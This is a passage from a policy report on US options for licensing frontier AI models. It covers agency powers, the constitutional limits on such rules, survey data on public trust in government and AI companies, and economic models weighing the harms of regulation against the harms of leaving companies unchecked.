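A requirement that models refuse questions about biological weapons probably falls into the harder category, but it could still survive. In 2010, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Requirements for secure data centers and a working shutdown procedure are legally safer because they don't depend on content. They are also the conditions officials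 can best judge before training. EFF, which helped bring the 1990s encryption cases, accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules, but considers controls especially suspect when officials impose them without clear and fair standards.

### What agencies can do without a new law

Courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency takes on a question of vast economic or political importance. Judges call this the major questions doctrine, and it would probably defeat any attempt to find a general AI licensing power in an old statute. The Institute for Law & AI has examined what officials could do with narrower powers:

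| Existing power | What officials could try | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Steer scarce chips to developers that meet safety conditions | No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War |
| Export control law | Require a license to send unpublished weights abroad | Generally exempts published software |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency | Exempts "informational materials", which might include weights |
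| Federal contracts | Require safety reviews from companies that sell to the government | A company can give up the contracts |
| Consumer protection law | Sue developers and settle for audits or the deletion of a model | Works one case at a time |

The Defense Production Act might also ease the antitrust problem. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and gives companies that follow them a defense against antitrust suits. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that developers could use such an agreement to pause or to set how fast training runs grow. Congress last extended the act in 2019, for six years, so this option depends on Congress renewing it.

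Export control law is the only one of these powers that officials have used to take a frontier model off the market. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the law fits model weights best, since they are the technology itself. But customers never receive Anthropic's weights, so controlling only the weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, including some of those needed to fix the model.

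To apply export controls to a model's customers, the Commerce Department has to treat using the model as receiving its technology. It could argue that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that the export rules don't treat giving a program's machine-readable code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though people can work backward from that code to the source code. The exemption for published software creates a stranger gap, because the department can control weights that a company keeps private but generally not those it has already released publicly.

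None of these powers lets an agency require an American company to get permission before training a model in the United States. Rozenshtein concludes that if the federal government wants to allow or block frontier models, Congress will have to provide meaningful standards and a defined process.

Even then, an agency normally has to publish proposed rules, invite comments and answer them, which can take longer than a generation of models lasts. Mark and Scher consider this the largest legal obstacle to approval regulation. Congress could reduce it by writing the first thresholds and deadlines into the statute and letting officials update them quickly. It should also say when a developer acquires a right to its permit, because from that point the Constitution may entitle the developer to notice and a hearing before officials take the permit away.

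## How public trust in companies and governments bears on the choice

A permit law would give officials power that companies now hold, and most Americans have little confidence in either. Large majorities still want more regulation, perhaps because people who expect officials to do a bad job may expect unregulated companies to do a worse one. Surveys can measure how many people expect this, but they can't establish whether companies would do worse.

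### Confidence in companies and in officials

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults from February 17 to 23. It asked how much confidence they had in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively" and in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly":

| Confidence | In the government | In companies |
|---|---|---|
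| A great deal or quite a bit | 5% | 8% |
| Some | 20% | 25% |
| Not too much | 41% | 38% |
| None | 26% | 21% |
| Not sure | 7% | 6% |

The government scores slightly lower than companies in Pew's results, but Pew asked about a different job for each, so this doesn't mean Americans would rather leave AI to the companies. The polling company Verasight asked people to choose between the two in a survey of 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, while the Commerce Department's controls on Anthropic's models were in force. According to *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 49 percent thought the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety, 16 percent chose the companies, and 35 percent weren't sure.

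Pew's question about the government also combines two worries. One person might have no confidence because they think officials don't understand AI, and another because they think officials would use their power to help their friends. Hiring experts would help with ignorance but not with favoritism.

Confidence in the government depends heavily on who runs it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives the share of each party's supporters with little or no confidence:

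| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Trump returned to office between the two surveys. A permit law would probably outlast the president who signed it, so voters who like the idea should imagine the other party running the permit office.

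Trust in businesses that use AI is a separate matter, since those businesses include banks and hospitals as well as developers. Gallup reports that this trust has declined. According to Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops*, 31 percent of Americans don't trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly.

### How firm the support for regulation is

When polls ask about AI regulation in general terms, most people want more of it. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens in the spring how much regulation AI should have, 48 percent answered "much more" and 27 percent "somewhat more". Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65 percent, including majorities of both parties, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that 63 percent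 think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly.

Some questions come closer to a permit. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found almost no difference between the parties on three of them:

| Proposal | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make companies publish safety tests of their most powerful systems | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Require independent review of those systems | 89% | 91% | 87% |
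| Let the government block a system found to pose a risk | 81% | 83% | 80% |

These figures probably overstate how firmly people want permits. Verasight's results list everyone as either for or against publication and independent review. On other questions in the same survey, people could say they weren't sure or didn't know enough, and a third or more did.

The question about blocking a system also assumes that someone has already found a risk. A permit office would often have to decide when the evidence is ambiguous, and people who would block a system proven to be dangerous might not want to block one that only might be.

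People can reject self-regulation without supporting a regulator. Public Citizen lists a YouGov poll from August 2023 in which 82 percent of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate themselves, but only 56 percent supported a federal agency to regulate AI.

None of these questions mentions a 60-day wait, its cost, or a Chinese competitor that wouldn't have to wait. On general priorities, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that most registered voters in a Fox News poll put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Gallup found that Americans want the country to advance in AI and to keep safety rules. Neither result shows how long a delay people would accept.

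Verasight tested how much a few words can affect support for a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. It told only some respondents, chosen at random, that the idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Naming him reduced support from 69 to 64 percent overall, and from 59 to 48 percent among Republicans. Opponents of a permit law would talk about China constantly, and that would very likely reduce support for the law.

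Most surveys also ask about releasing models rather than training them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) came closer to asking about training permits, with a question on a global ban on data centers large enough to train AI smarter than humans. But a ban differs from a permit, and the study averaged the answers with those on two other bans, one of them on sentient robots.

### What people want in seven countries

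Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in their purpose (safety or innovation), in who would write the rules (government authorities or technology firms), and in whether they were national or international. This let the researchers measure how much each feature affected people's choices by itself.

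Safety mattered most. People were 12 percentage points likelier to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. The preference for rules written by governments was only about a quarter as large, and it wasn't universal:

| Country | Safety or innovation? | Government or companies? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
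| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

The 12-point gap qualifies the 89 percent figures. When people have to choose between safety and innovation, they still favor safety, but many pick innovation. However, the experiment didn't cover permits or frontier developers, and people had no clear preference between government and company rules for AI in the workplace.

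Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people whether AI needs regulation at all. Those who trusted their government were no more likely than others to say it does, and neither trust in technology firms nor political ideology made a clear difference. People who thought AI was risky were more supportive of regulation, as were those who correctly answered three factual questions about AI.

### Why distrustful people might want more regulation

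The weak connection between trust and support for AI rules is surprising, because economists have found a strong one between trust and regulation in general. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compared up to 57 countries, measuring distrust by the share of people who said you can't be too careful in dealing with others, and regulation by the number of steps needed to open a business legally. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in regulation. Nordic and English-speaking countries had high trust and few steps, while Mediterranean, Latin American and African countries typically had low trust and many steps.

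This is puzzling, because distrustful countries often have corrupt officials too. Aghion and colleagues explain it with a model in which some people are honest and others aren't. Any business earns its owner something between 0 and 1, but a dishonest owner's business also harms everyone else, for example by polluting. If society regulates, owners need an official's permission. Honest officials refuse everyone, since they can't tell which owners are honest. Dishonest officials sell permission for a bribe, which honest owners won't pay.

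Suppose that each dishonest business does 2 units of harm. The total gain or loss to society is then:

| Share of people who are honest | Without regulation | With regulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | −0.63 |
| Half | −0.5 | −0.16 |
| 80% | +0.1 | −0.03 |

In the first row, every official is corrupt, yet regulation cuts the loss by more than half. Officials profit most by demanding a bribe of 0.5, which only half of the owners can afford, so the other half of the harmful businesses never open. The article's summary is "Government is bad, but business is worse." Once about 73 percent of people are honest, regulation does more harm than good because it stops too many honest businesses.

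The model also explains why dishonesty and regulation persist together in some countries. Where officials sell permission, people don't benefit from being honest, so parents have less reason to teach honesty. Their children grow up to be dishonest owners and officials, and voters keep demanding regulation. Countries where most people are honest have little regulation, and people there continue to benefit from honesty.

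Survey evidence from formerly communist countries supports part of this. In 2006, people there who distrusted the government were about 3 percentage points more likely than others to prefer a planned economy to a market one, even though a planned economy would give that government more power. People who distrusted foreign companies were about 8 points more likely than others to prefer a planned economy.

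The theory has some serious limits:

- Aghion and colleagues couldn't isolate a cause of distrust that had no other effect on regulation, so the comparison between countries doesn't prove that distrust causes regulation.
- The correlation disappeared among poor countries.
- People who distrusted companies were more likely to want the government to take more responsibility, but the difference was only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Distrust of civil servants made no clear difference.

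The AI survey only partly fits the theory. Brazil is in a region of low trust and heavy regulation, yet Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms. American Democrats fit better, since they have the least confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI but still overwhelmingly want it to be able to block dangerous systems.

The model's main weakness when applied to frontier AI is that officials in it can do only two bad things, refuse a good business or take a bribe. The model leaves out the possibility that officials could use a permit to silence a critic or make a chatbot favor the ruling party. If it included these abuses, regulation by corrupt officials might be worse than no regulation.

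### When a permit does more harm than good

Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues (2003), in *The New Comparative Economics*, take the danger from the state more seriously. They argue that every society has to trade off "disorder", meaning harm by private people and companies, against "dictatorship", meaning harm by the state or by people who use its power. Dictatorship in this sense includes regulatory capture as well as tyranny.

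Djankov and colleagues rank four ways to control business by how much power each gives the state: market pressure, private lawsuits, regulation and state ownership. Each step toward more state power generally reduces disorder but increases the risk of dictatorship. The best choice minimizes the total loss from both, and it differs between countries. Where government is transparent and the press is free, officials are less able to abuse their power, so more regulation is worthwhile.

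The case for regulation is strongest when one side of a lawsuit can overwhelm the other. In the United States after the Civil War, railroads and other large companies injured workers and customers, then hired better lawyers than their victims or bribed the judges. Lawsuits no longer worked well for holding companies to account, and regulators took over much of that job. Someone who sued a frontier developer today would also face an opponent with far more money and technical knowledge.

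The framework doesn't say how to measure dictatorship, but invented numbers show how the trade-off works. Suppose that company misconduct causes an expected loss of $10 billion, and that a permit system would cut this to $5 billion and cost $1 billion to run. If the government misused the system, the damage would be $60 billion. The net gain is:

loss prevented − running cost − (chance of misuse × cost of misuse)

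With a 5 percent chance of misuse, the permit has a net gain of 5 − 1 − 3 = $1 billion, and with a 10 percent chance it has a net loss of $2 billion. The break-even point is 6.7 percent, and a legislator cannot learn from a survey whether a government's chance of misuse is above or below it.

Distrust of companies doesn't settle the matter either. If companies are twice as dangerous as people thought, the expected loss is $20 billion. A permit that still halves the loss is worth having as long as the chance of misuse is below 15 percent. But if companies are so good at hiding things that a permit prevents only $3 billion of the loss, the break-even point falls to 3.3 percent, and the permit is harder to justify than in the original example even though the companies are worse.

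It makes more sense to ask what would reduce the misuse. Starting from the 10 percent case, the table shows how three safeguards might change the result, in billions of dollars:

| Safeguard | Loss prevented | Running cost | Chance of misuse | Cost of misuse | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 10% | 60 | −2 |
| Quick court review | 5 | 1.5 | 10% | 30 | +0.5 |
| Published rules | 5 | 1 | 6% | 60 | +0.4 |
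| Independent assessors | 6 | 2 | 8% | 60 | −0.8 |
| All three | 6 | 2.5 | 4.8% | 30 | +2.1 |

A court can't always stop an official from refusing a permit for a bad reason, but it can end the refusal sooner and limit the damage from misuse. Published rules make misuse less likely because outsiders can see when officials treat two companies differently. Anthropic wants any power to block releases to come with a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026).

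Assessors can help with both kinds of misconduct. They find dangers that officials would miss, and an official who wants to punish a company has to contradict their written findings. In this example, though, their benefits are too small to justify using them, and they would do worse if companies could pick lenient assessors or officials could dismiss those who gave unwelcome answers.

In the United States, the government can misuse its power over AI even without a permit law, since officials have already delayed and withdrawn models without one. The calculation so far treats that risk as zero. If the chance of serious misuse is already 8 percent and a permit law would raise it to 10, only the extra 2 points, which cost $1.2 billion, count against the law. The permit then produces a net gain of $2.8 billion instead of a $2 billion loss.

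A well-written law could even reduce misuse by replacing private letters and informal requests with published rules and court review. If the chance of misuse fell from 8 percent to 5 percent, the law would be worth $5.8 billion more. This works only if the law takes away officials' informal powers. If officials keep those powers and gain control over permits as well, people who fear the government are right to object.

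### Whether companies and officials deserve trust

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness depends on how someone behaves. A patient who trusts a careless surgeon would be better off trusting less. Similarly, a campaign that raised confidence in AI companies without making them safer would only make the public easier to harm.

Distrust is sometimes accurate. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that answers to the standard survey question about trust may reflect how trustworthy other people are. In their model, people in corrupt societies correctly expect dishonesty.

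People have much less information when they judge AI developers. Verasight asked adults whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether the disputed model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and 56 percent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Only 6 percent of Americans told Pew that they use Claude, and using a chatbot reveals almost nothing about how well its developer guards the model's weights.

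The changes between 2024 and 2026 are also hard to explain by competence alone. Republicans seem to think the government has become better at regulating AI, while Democrats seem to think it has become worse, and they can't both be right. Both might still be reasoning sensibly if they expect officials from their own party to protect what they care about. Each party will sometimes be out of power, which is a reason to limit what any official can do with a permit.

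People also infer too much about a proposed rule from the motives of the company behind it. In a Verasight survey, 43 percent of respondents said AI companies designed their proposed regulations mainly to benefit themselves, and only 9 percent thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public. That suspicion is healthy, but a company's motives don't determine whether its proposal is good.

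Legislators should estimate the chance of misconduct from what companies and officials have done and what they could get away with. The companies' uneven record on voluntary promises and the government's secret review framework are better evidence than the shares of people who lack confidence in the companies (59 percent) and in the government (67 percent).

If nobody believes the permit office, its approval won't reassure a hospital that is deciding whether to use a model. The office can fix this only by giving people something they can check, such as its reasons for approving a model and a record of what went wrong afterward.

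### How much public opinion should count

Some people would give these surveys little weight because the public knows little about AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) notes that public knowledge of measures such as the European Union's AI Act is limited, and that support for a rule depends partly on how it is described. Support also tends to rise when people learn about specific risks.

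The support doesn't seem to come from ignorance, however. If it did, people who knew more about AI should want less regulation, but Lundgren and Tallberg found that they want more. Their test was short, and a person who can recognize a deepfake may know nothing about training runs. Still, the finding makes it hard to dismiss the majority as frightened because they don't understand the technology.

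It is better to separate the questions the public can judge from those it can't. Engineers have no special authority over whether to accept slower progress in return for less danger, or whether elected officials or company founders should make the final decision, because both questions are about what people value. Public opinion should count for a great deal on both, particularly since the people exposed to the risks never agreed to them.

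Public trust should count for very little in choosing between a training compute threshold of 10^25 operations and one of 10^26, or in deciding whether a particular model is safe enough to release. In drug regulation, voters elect legislators who decide that someone must check drugs and who can replace the people in charge if the checking goes badly, but voters don't choose the dose the FDA approves. A majority also can't authorize everything. For example, officials who punish a company for its speech break the law, however unpopular the company is.

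Opinion is also likely to change. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear power, where support for regulation changes with major accidents and with how dangerous people think the technology is. A legislature that waited for a disaster would have plenty of public support but very little time to write a careful law.

Public opinion probably has too little influence on American policy at the moment. According to Chatham House, lobbying reportedly cut the voluntary review period in the June executive order from a planned 90 days to 30. The companies noticed this change, which few voters could have done.

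A legislator can't take 89 percent support for independent review as a mandate for training permits, because most of these surveys had no question about permits. Harbath found in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that American voters want a plan for regulating AI but disapprove of every government use of AI in the poll. They might well want officials to check the companies but not to control the technology.

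One way to test whether public support for permits is well informed would be to choose a few hundred people by lot, pay them to spend several days questioning developers, officials and critics, and then ask them about an actual permit bill. They would hear about the harm a 60-day delay might do, what China might do in the meantime, and how a president could abuse the system. If most of them still wanted permits, it would be much harder to argue that the public didn't know what it was asking for.
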